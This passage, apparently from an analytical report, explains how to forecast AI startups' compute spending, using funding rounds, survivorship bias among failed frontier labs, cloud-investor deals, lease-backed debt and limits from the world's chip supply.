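Inflection still had money. At the 2023–24 rents of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the planned cluster would have cost $390–580 million a year, so the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised could have paid for two or three years. But keeping up with the frontier, at a growth factor of 3, would have raised the second year's cost to $1.2–1.7 billion. Pi had about a million daily users but almost no revenue, so investors would have had to pay for all of it and believe that the company could beat OpenAI.

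The general arithmetic is harsh. Suppose a startup has enough money for Y years at today's rate of spending, and its spending grows by a factor g each year. The money lasts t years, where

(gᵗ − 1) ÷ ln g = Y.

With g at 3, cash that would last two years at a constant rate of spending runs out in just under 13 months. At the start of 2025, MiniMax had enough cash for three and a half years of constant losses, but it would have lasted 17 months if those losses had tripled each year. A startup on the frontier path has to start raising its next round almost as soon as it closes the last one, and each round has to be about three times as big. This may be why Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha all stopped competing at the frontier or scaled back their ambitions in 2024.

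### Character.AI: the compute budget ended two years before the company did

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The company raised $43 million and then, in March 2023, another $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

Unlike Inflection, Character.AI had a popular product with some paying subscribers. It also became very good at running models cheaply, and in June 2024 it claimed to have cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022, but the savings didn't cover the cost of training. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and hired both founders and part of the research team. That autumn, interim chief executive Dominic Perella told the Financial Times that training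 frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large startup budget. Character.AI stopped building them and relied more on models that others had released openly.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In a data set of failures, dating its exit by the bankruptcy would overstate its time at the frontier as five years, when it had competed there for less than three. Inflection and Adept would still count as survivors if the data set only tracked bankruptcies.

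Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the founders of a startup in 2024, and each had far more computing power than the startup did. The researchers presumably went on using at least as much compute as before. Such hires barely affect the accuracy of a forecast of the whole industry's compute, but they make a forecast of the startup's own budget wrong afterward.

### Stability AI: the bill was nine times the revenue

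Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download for free. It raised $101 million two months later and began training language, video and audio models as well. According to Forbes, it was on course in 2023 to spend $99 million on compute and $54 million on wages and other operating costs, with revenue of $11 million. The projected loss of $142 million was more than the $101 million it had raised in that round.

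Stability AI fell behind on its cloud bills, so for a while its suppliers covered part of its shortfall, not entirely by choice. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. In a rescue that June, new investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future commitments. The company now focuses on tools for film, music, advertising and games.

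Those cancelled commitments were worth three years of compute at the 2023 rate, and they never became an expense. A forecast that counted them as future spending would have been far too high.

A startup can survive compute bills larger than its revenue. MiniMax's compute cost 5.5 times its revenue in 2024, and the company is still growing. It ended that year with enough cash to cover its losses for three and a half years, while Stability AI had enough for less than a year after its funding round. Stability AI also gave its best-known product away, which made it hard to charge for the next one.

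### How often a startup stays at the frontier

Three of the fourteen companies (21%) reached the frontier. With so few cases, the 90% confidence interval runs from 6% to 47%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the companies' outcomes as independent. They competed for the same investors, chips and customers, so if Inflection had reached the frontier, another company might not have.

Changing the rule moves the base rate a lot.

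| Rule | Companies | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fourteen, counting those that reached the frontier | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| The same, but the company must still be independent | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Adding 01.AI, Baichuan, StepFun and Reka | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Only those that had raised $1 billion by the end of 2024 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| The fourteen, counting any still training large general models in pursuit of the leaders | 14 | 7 | 50% |

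The second row excludes xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Whether to exclude it depends on the question, since its budget kept growing under its new owner. The third row adds four lesser-known startups that also meet the original rule. There are surely others, and almost none of them could have reached the frontier without becoming famous, so a complete list would lower the rate further.

The 43% rate is based on seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Mistral, Moonshot and MiniMax. It may be too high for forecasting a startup that has just raised a huge sum, because several of the seven could raise a billion dollars only because their early models had done well, and the billion-dollar cutoff therefore excludes many failures. The rate is also sensitive to that cutoff, since Cohere and Z.ai fell just short of it and including them would lower the rate to 33%. Inflection is the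 closest match in the group for a startup that raises a billion dollars before it has built anything.

The base rate still applies to startups with strong founding teams. Inflection's founders included a co-founder of DeepMind, Character.AI's included an inventor of the transformer, and Adept's chief executive had been a vice-president at OpenAI. Investors gave these companies large sums because of such people, and a larger company then hired them away. A famous team makes a large first round more likely, but it also gives the founders the attractive option of joining a larger company when the second or third round looks difficult.

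### What leaving out the failures does to the growth factor

The bias appears in real figures even for a single year. From 2024 to 2025, compute spending grew by a factor of 3.0 at Anthropic, 2.4 at OpenAI, 1.5 at MiniMax and roughly 1.4 at Z.ai. It almost certainly fell at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which all stopped trying to build frontier models during 2024. The average growth factor for the two frontier companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, is 2.7, while the median for all seven companies is roughly 1.4.

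Over five years, the difference becomes very large. Suppose fourteen startups each spend $50 million on compute in their first year and then fare roughly as the real fourteen did. Three stay at the frontier and increase their spending by a factor of 3.5 a year. Four follow behind and double their spending every year. Seven double their spending once and then keep it flat, which overstates the spending of those that shut down their research altogether.

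| | Companies | Multiple after five years | $50 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 3 | 525 | $26 billion |
| Following | 4 | 32 | $1.6 billion |
| Stopped growing | 7 | 2 | $0.1 billion |
| Average of all fourteen | | 123 | $6.1 billion |
| Median of all fourteen | | 17 | $0.85 billion |

A forecaster who studied only the three winners would predict $26 billion for a new startup, about thirty times the median outcome. The average of $6.1 billion is also a poor prediction, because no company in the group ends up near it. The three winners account for 92% of the group's spending, so industry totals keep growing at close to the winners' pace even as most entrants drop out.

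A startup's chance of staying at the frontier matters almost as much as the growth factor. If that chance is 6% instead of 21%, the average multiple falls from 123 to about 44, and at 47% it rises to about 250, a nearly sixfold range. Raising the winners' growth factor from 2.7 to 4.1 increases their five-year multiple eightfold. People who forecast compute spending tend to argue about the growth factor and leave out the chance of staying at the frontier.

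The right growth factor depends on the purpose of the forecast. A regulator who wants to know how large the biggest budgets will get should use the winners' growth factor, because some company will probably be at the frontier whichever startups fail. An investor in one startup needs the range of growth factors for the whole group, including the half whose budgets stopped growing. If a forecast assumes that the startup will still be at the frontier in five years, the winners' factor is also correct, but the forecaster should state that assumption and give its probability separately.

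## How much of a funding round goes on compute

A growth factor needs a first-year budget to multiply. A new startup has no revenue, so that budget has to come out of the money it raises:

annual compute budget = size of the round × share spent on compute ÷ years the round must last

| Share spent on compute | Years | $100 million round | $1 billion round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | $13 million | $133 million |
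| 60% | 1.5 | $40 million | $400 million |
| 80% | 1 | $80 million | $800 million |

In the middle row, the billion-dollar round pays for $400 million of compute a year, enough to rent about 23,000 chips at $2 an hour. xAI spent more than that on Grok 4's final run alone.

The 60% is close to compute's share of spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025, and Stability AI's plan for 2023 implied 65%. The share can be much lower in a company's first year, as it was at MiniMax in 2022. It can also be high when a small team uses a lot of chips. According to press reports quoted by Where's Your Ed At, Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on training servers in 2024 and $160 million on its 521 research and development staff. Those figures leave out other costs, so compute's share of total spending was lower than they suggest.

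Founders rarely publish how long a round lasts, so this is harder to know. But dividing a year's compute spending by the money raised just before that year combines the share of the round spent on compute and the round's duration in a single number.

| Money raised | Compute spending in the following year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2022: $86 million | $51 million | 0.60 |
| Stability AI, 2022: $101 million | $99 million (planned) | 0.98 |
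| Anthropic, 2022: $580 million | $433 million | 0.75 |
| Mistral, mid-2023: $114 million | $40 million (planned) | 0.36 |
| Inflection, mid-2023: $1.3 billion | $390–580 million (planned) | 0.30–0.45 |
| MiniMax, 2023: $339 million | $167 million | 0.49 |
| MiniMax, 2024: $831 million | about $250 million | 0.30 |

The two highest ratios are poor guides because Stability AI couldn't pay its bills and Anthropic raised a lot more money during 2023. The other five range from 0.30 to 0.60, with a median just under 0.4, so the middle row above uses 60% over 18 months. The two largest sums have low ratios, so 0.35 may be a better guess for a billion-dollar round, though this is very little data.

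The formula also gives an average, but a startup trying to keep up with the frontier won't spend evenly. If it has $600 million for compute over 18 months and its rate of spending triples each year, it will spend about $286 million in the first twelve months and $314 million in the last six. By the end it will be spending more than $800 million a year, twice the average. A forecast for the first calendar year should therefore be lower than the formula's figure.

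### What founders said they would buy

Anthropic said it would concentrate on research at first after its $124 million Series A, but didn't say how it would divide the money. If yearly compute spending were 0.4 times the round, it would be about $50 million. Eleven months later the company raised another $580 million for what it called "large-scale experimental infrastructure". It had about 40 employees at the time, who would have cost $20 million a year at $500,000 each, so even a much larger staff would have left most of the money for compute.

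Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024) is a public copy of the pitch that the company's founders wrote for seed investors in 2023. They planned to rent 1,536 H100s for a full year from September 2023, although they thought a competitive model needed such a cluster for only a few months. At the 2023 price of about $3 an hour per GPU, a year's rent comes to about $40 million.

The company raised €105 million ($113.5 million) a month after its launch (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*). The planned cluster would have used 36% of the round. The founders gave no budget for the rest, but some would have gone on salaries and licensed data. They expected to raise again in the third quarter of 2024, as the year of rented chips ran out, and a cautious founder would also keep a reserve in case that round came late.

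For that next round, the founders expected to need "200M" (they named no currency) to train models better than GPT-4. They put GPT-4's own cost at a few hundred million dollars. Founders and outside analysts often mean different things by the cost of a model, and Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for GPT-4's training run alone. Multiplying that by 8 to include all the research behind the run gives $320 million, which is about what the founders said.

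AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relays figures from a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained. In 2023, Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, which would need 10^25 FLOP and tens of thousands of GPUs.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost far less than $1 billion. At 40% utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $21 million on H100s, and 20,000 of them would finish it in about two weeks. Even with a multiplier of 8, the research bill is only $170 million. The $1 billion may have included salaries, older chips and the cost of serving customers, or the FLOP figure may have been too low by a factor of ten. In either case, the dollar figure is the useful one for a budget, and it comes to $667 million a year.

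Anthropic spent far more than it had planned. If its whole compute bill for 2024 followed the monthly pattern of its Amazon bill, it spent roughly $1.9 billion on compute in the 18 months after the deck leaked. Investors had also promised it about $16 billion by March 2025, three times its goal, counting the rounds in Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* and a second $4 billion from Amazon that the article omits.

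Mistral also beat its plan. It raised €385 million in December 2023, according to Orrick's *Shaping the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023), nearly twice the planned amount and at least seven months early. But both companies were among the more successful startups of their time. Stability AI's and Inflection's plans turned out to be too high.

### Why spending rises in steps

Investors usually fund frontier research one stage at a time, looking at the results before deciding whether to fund a larger stage. Mistral's founders planned explicitly for this. Their first family of models was meant to prove their competence to investors, among others, and the Series A would then fund models on larger infrastructure.

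| Company | First round | Next round | Months between | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $124 million, 2021 | $580 million, 2022 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Inflection | $225 million, 2022 | $1.3 billion, 2023 | about 12 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | €105 million, 2023 | €385 million, 2023 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Reflection AI | $130 million, early 2025 | $2 billion, late 2025 | 7 | 15 |
| Mirendil | $200 million, 2026 | $1 billion, 2026 | 5 | 5 |

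Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, builds open models. Its first figure combines a seed round and a Series A. Mirendil is a San Francisco lab led by a former DeepMind researcher. Its figures come from Rojas (2026), *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*.

If a company spends the same share of each round on compute over the same length of time, a round five times as large allows five times the compute budget almost at once. The table includes only companies that raised a second round, so it omits the fall in compute budget at companies that didn't.

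A startup can show investors enough to win its next round without a finished product. By its Series B, Anthropic had published research on how small language models work inside and on training models to be helpful and harmless, but it had nothing on sale. Investors' fear of missing out probably helps too. Anthropic warned in its 2023 deck that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

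Compute bills rise more smoothly than funding. According to Where's Your Ed At, Anthropic's monthly payment to Amazon's cloud business jumped from $74 million to $101 million in April 2024, barely moved for two months, then jumped by another third in October. These increases of about 35% look like blocks of new chips coming into use, but they are much smaller than the steps between funding rounds. A startup living on its first round can't spread out its growth the way a company with several investors and long contracts can.

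For a young startup, the date of the next round can matter more than the growth factor. Suppose a company that spends $40 million a year raises a round five times as large. If the round closes in January, the company can spend $200 million that year, but if it closes in December, the year's total will be close to $40 million.

### Converting a round into chip-hours

Morgan (2025), in *Anthropic Raises 285 Million GPU-Hours Equivalent In Series E Funding*, a trade press article in The Next Platform, suggests measuring AI funding in rented GPU-hours because rent makes up the vast majority of what such companies spend. According to Techzine, Microsoft's cloud charged $98.32 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs, or $12.29 per GPU, so Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025 would buy 285 million GPU-hours.

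The idea is sound, but the result is much too low. The method uses the advertised on-demand rental rate, about six times the $2 an hour that a large customer might pay on a long contract. At $2, the same money buys 1.75 billion chip-hours, enough to run 200,000 H100s for a year instead of 32,500. The method also assumes that the company spends the whole round on compute. If it spends 60% at that rate, it gets about 1.05 billion chip-hours, nearly four times the published figure and enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's.

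Chip-hours are most useful for checking whether a plan is possible. A startup that spent an entire $100 million round on compute could buy 50 million H100-hours, but a model on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 246 million. Chip-hours are less useful for comparing rounds from different years. Techzine converts all of Anthropic's funding since 2021 into H100-hours at the same price, although H100s were not available to rent in 2021.

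### When the investor sells cloud computing

Much of the money invested in AI startups comes from cloud providers. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The agreements require the AI company to spend a large portion of its partner's investment on that partner's cloud, which the FTC staff call circular spending.

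A startup can spend an ordinary investor's money on salaries or keep it in the bank for years. When a cloud company invests on the condition that the startup spend part of the money on its services, the contract fixes part of the compute share. Suppose a startup raises $1 billion, including $400 million from a cloud company that requires it to spend 80% of that investment on its services. If the startup spends 40–80% of the remaining $600 million on compute, its total compute spending is $560–800 million, compared with $400–800 million without the condition.

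EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. After discounts and credits, Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business about $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If it kept paying at September's rate through December, the two-year total was about $5.6 billion, or 70% of Amazon's investment. Anthropic also had other investors and growing revenue, so these payments can't be traced to Amazon's money, but a forecaster who assumed that cloud payments to Amazon would equal most of its investment would have been right.

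Spending on compute can also exceed the investment. OpenAI's 2025 costs included up to $17 billion paid to Microsoft, more than Microsoft had reportedly invested by the end of 2024.

Newer deals tie funding to compute even more closely. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic offers up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, depending on compute milestones. Google's offer of up to $20 billion is less closely tied to compute, because it depends partly on revenue targets. The long contracts that accompany these investments can be much bigger than the investments. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, about six times the $18 billion that Amazon had invested by June 2026.

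Headline figures still need care. Google promised Anthropic $2 billion in October 2023 but paid only $500 million upfront, so putting the full amount into the formula for 2024 would have been wrong. An investment from a cloud company also doesn't necessarily come with a cloud contract. Alphabet, Google's parent, joined a $1.2 billion seed round in December 2026 for Discovery Loop, a startup led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced no cloud contract with Alphabet.

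Funding rounds stop predicting a company's compute spending once customers pay for the compute. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so dividing its latest round by two years would give almost no information about its compute bill.

### How first rounds have grown

Anthropic's $124 million was a very large first round in 2021. By 2024 a famous founder could raise $1 billion, as OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever did that September for his startup Safe Superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025.

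The cost of a frontier model rose too, so the fairer measure is how many frontier training runs a first round could buy.

| Startup and date | First round | A frontier run at about that time | Round ÷ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, June 2023 | $114 million | GPT-4, about $80 million at rental prices | 1.4 |
| Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | $1 billion | GPT-4.5, about $390 million | 2.6 |
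| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $2 billion | Grok 4, about $490 million | 4.1 |
| Discovery Loop, December 2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.2–1.7 billion, extrapolated | 0.7–1.0 |

First rounds grew faster than training costs until 2025, but Discovery Loop's first round would buy at most one frontier training run. The last row depends on an extrapolated cost, and these are only a few of the best-funded startups, so the decline may not apply to others. Even Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion wouldn't have covered a year of leading research in 2025, which would have cost nearly $5 billion assuming a multiplier of 10.

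Not all of these companies are trying to match the biggest general models, and some may spend little of their money at first. Discovery Loop, which wants to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering, had 43 employees when it announced its round. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $22 million a year, less than 2% of the round. Dean writes that the company already runs experiments comparable to those of much larger organisations, but does not say how many chips it uses. Based on the lowest and highest rows of the first table, its 2027 budget could be anywhere from $160 million to $960 million, and nothing the company has published narrows that range.

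In June 2026, Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, up to $6.3 billion in total (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At $4.50 per chip-hour, that rents about 46,000 Blackwell chips. The yearly bill of $1.8 billion is almost as much as the $2 billion round Reflection had raised the previous autumn, so the startup would need new money within about a year, even before paying salaries.

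*SpaceX与Reflection AI签署数十亿美元算力供应协议*, a Chinese news report by 杨, mentions that Reflection AI was already in talks to raise $2.5 billion, which would pay for less than 17 months of its compute contract with SpaceX. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, during which Reflection would pay about $450 million. The contract is good evidence of what Reflection planned to spend in late 2026, but for 2029 it mostly shows what the founders hope to afford.

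### Does a big first round mean faster growth?

A large first round gives a startup a larger starting compute budget. At a growth factor of 3.5 a year, starting with ten times the budget is worth about 1.8 years of growth. It is less clear that the budget then grows any faster.

A large first round arguably makes the next one easier to raise, because the startup can reserve a big cluster, hire well-known researchers and train an impressive model sooner. But a large first round also usually comes with a high valuation, and the next investors will want evidence that the company is worth even more. A good small model can impress them if the startup raised $50 million, but probably not if it raised $2 billion.

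The older startups provide little evidence for faster growth. First rounds at Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral, MiniMax and Stability AI ranged from about $86 million to $225 million. Inflection raised the most but stopped competing within two years, while Anthropic, which raised the second most, reached the frontier. Five companies are too few to settle the question, and the billion-dollar startups founded since 2024 haven't published enough accounts to be included.

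A startup that spends more on compute in its first year should usually have a lower growth factor afterwards. Suppose two startups both need to spend $20 billion in their fifth year to stay at the frontier. If one spends $30 million in its first year, its spending has to grow by a factor of 5.1 a year. If the other spends $300 million, it needs a factor of only 2.9. A forecaster who combines the first-year budget from a billion-dollar round with the growth factor from Anthropic's early years would therefore count the same advantage twice.

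## How revenue, debt and long contracts raise the budget, and what limits it

A startup that spends $400 million on compute in its first year and increases that by a factor of 3.5 a year needs $17 billion in its fourth. Very few companies can raise that much by selling shares, let alone several times as much the year after. By then most of the money has to come from customers and lenders. In any year,

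compute spending = revenue − other costs + money from investors and lenders + savings used up

A new startup has only the last two terms. Anthropic moved from relying on investors to relying on revenue within about a year.

| Quarter | Compute expense as share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 251% | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 176% | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 149% | $0.67 |
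| Q4 2025 | 145% | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 72% | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 48% | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 58% | $1.72 |

Throughout 2025, Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute bill, so investors paid for the rest of it and for all other expenses. From early 2026, revenue covered the whole compute bill.

The rise from 48% to 58% in the third quarter was less serious than it looks. Costly short-term compute explains much of it, and the $567 million operating loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, according to Rijo. Excluding those charges and $1.1 billion of staff pay in shares, Anthropic's non-compute costs were about $4.6 billion, so it could have spent roughly $12.4 billion on compute, or 73% of revenue, without drawing on savings.

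Going from 58% to 73% would allow about a quarter more compute, but a company can only do that once. After that, its compute budget can't grow faster than its revenue unless someone else supplies money.

### The loop between revenue and compute

Compute also helps produce the revenue that pays for it. Inference compute serves customers, their payments buy more compute, and some of that trains better models, which attract more customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $4 of revenue per dollar of inference compute. A company with customers waiting can earn back the cost of extra inference compute several times over and put the surplus into research.

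The loop stops working when demand runs out, because the company still owes rent on chips that nobody is using. Demand is hard to predict even for the best-documented companies. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye consider two explanations. Coding agents may have become good enough at the end of 2025 to cause a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, but only threefold the next year. Or each improvement in the models may open up new uses, in which case growth could stay fast for years. They also note that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again, although the dates and amounts are uncertain.

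*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two paths for Anthropic's revenue in the four quarters after September 2026. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace of 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by two-thirds every quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, revenue will total $81.7 billion. With compute at 58% of revenue, the two paths allow compute budgets of $112 billion and $47 billion, a very wide range for a forecast one year ahead.

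### Borrowing against a lease

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Other companies borrowed this money, and Anthropic pays rent.

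In the chip deal, Anthropic promises to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for five years. A special-purpose company, which exists only for this deal, borrows from investors on the strength of that promise. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. The racks are the collateral, so the lenders can have them sold if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment delivered.

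Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover part of any loss. The debt has three layers.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the special-purpose company still owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $8 billion, the A lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $12 billion, and the B lenders recover nothing. If the racks sell for $22 billion, the A lenders get their $20 billion, Broadcom pays nothing, and the B lenders recover $2 billion. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly at most $29 billion.

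The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 lenders also get repaid first.

Repaying $34.5 billion in full over five years at about 6% interest would take rent of $8.2 billion a year. The actual rent could be lower if the lenders expect the racks to keep some of their value. That $8.2 billion was nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2025, but only about six weeks of revenue by the third quarter of 2026. A forecaster should add the yearly rent, not the $34.5 billion, to the compute budget.

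The data-centre debt works similarly. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and passes the capacity on to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the debt pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI suspects lenders worry about construction delays and the limits on what Google would pay.

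A second, much larger chip deal followed in October 2026. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom has again agreed to absorb losses.

These deals make the growth of compute budgets depend heavily on suppliers' promises. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose one of its biggest customers and also owe lenders billions of dollars. A default would be most likely during an AI industry slump, when used chips would sell for little. The arrangement is much less useful to a young startup. Even though Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, a supplier backed 87% of the first chip debt, and Broadcom has little reason to risk billions on a company with no customers.

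### What $900 billion of commitments means for one year

In its November filings, Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion, covering almost two decades. EconoTimes gives the totals for the next year and for the period to the end of 2030, and the rest of the schedule can be calculated from these.

| Period | Commitments, US$ billion | Average per year, US$ billion |
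|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The $900.9 billion is a total for the whole period, and half of it falls after 2030. It is more than 40 times the $21.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the year to September 2026. Spreading the total evenly gives $47 billion a year, which is too low for 2027 and of little use for estimating 2040.

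The schedule is most useful for the coming year, when it implies a growth factor of about 3.2. After that, if commitments grew smoothly to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, they would rise by only 25% a year. That rate is a poor forecast of spending in 2029 because Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) already mentions another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total.

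Anthropic may also never spend some of the money it has committed. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier raising money or finding a building, or comes with a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Almost all of this $213.8 billion falls after September 2027. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the first twelve months, only $4.3 billion was conditional.

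The rest is largely fixed, whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. Its revenue is much less certain. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of it came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or cancel with little or no warning, as Kahn reports. In June, customers had committed to pay about $10.8 billion in the future, less than a sixth of what Anthropic has to pay for compute and infrastructure in one year. The company has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

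### How a company decides how much to order

Data centres take years to build, so a company has to order compute long before it knows how much its customers will want. In Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says that "if you buy too much compute, you go out of business," and that a company that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier.

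Rao calls the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty", because small differences in monthly growth lead to very different results. Over two years, revenue grows to 6.3 times its starting level at 8% a month, 9.8 times at 10%, and 15 times at 12%. Anthropic considers scenarios across this range over one to two years and works out how much compute it would need in each. It also reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

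Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if the company orders compute for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue expects $100 billion the next year and commits to spending 60% of that, or $60 billion, on compute. If revenue reaches only $50 billion, the compute bill alone exceeds revenue by $10 billion.

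Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a case near the 10th percentile, meaning growth would turn out higher about nine times in ten. Rao says the company wants to end up near the top of the range. Both can be true if Anthropic signs long contracts for the low case and buys short-term compute when demand turns out higher. Its third-quarter accounts fit that explanation, since about half of its compute came under short-term commitments.

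Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contracts with 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. That helps Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could withdraw the chips before replacements arrive.

A forecaster can use the same method, taking the long contracts as the low-case budget and adding short-term purchases according to demand. For a company like this, a surprise in revenue could change the compute budget within a few months.

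### The limit from the world's supply of chips

Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6 times in 2023. If additions keep growing at that pace, the total stock of compute will eventually grow at the same rate. A company whose compute grows faster takes a larger share of the world's supply each year:

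years to reach a target share = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(company's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)

OpenAI had roughly 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company with 12% that quadruples its compute each year, while the world's grows by a factor of 2.5, reaches half in about three years:

ln(50 ÷ 12) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.5) = 3.0

The answer is sensitive to how fast the world's total stock of compute grows. That stock has grown faster than 2.5 times a year, tripling in 2025 and growing by an average factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

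| Growth in the world's compute | Years to reach half if the company's compute triples each year | Years if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | Never | 5.0 |
| 3.3 | Never | 7.4 |

These growth factors are for compute, not spending. If the company quadrupled its spending instead, better chips would make its compute grow about sixfold, and it would go from 12% to half in less than two years.

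OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to grow this fast, which brings the limit closer. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. They use about 80% of the supply within five years. If the supply grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead, they would need all of it in about three and a half years.

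Once the leading companies have used up this room, their spending would grow by no more than a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), assuming the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and chips improve by the usual factor of 1.49. A forecast for a frontier company should lower the yearly growth factor from 3 or 4 towards about 1.7 as the company's share gets large, probably around 2029 or 2030.

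A new startup is far below this limit. The 23,000 chips it could rent for $400 million a year are about 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it quadrupled its compute every year while the world's grew 2.5 times, it would have only about 1% after five years. But it may struggle to get chips during a shortage, because it has to outbid companies that sign contracts for billions of dollars.

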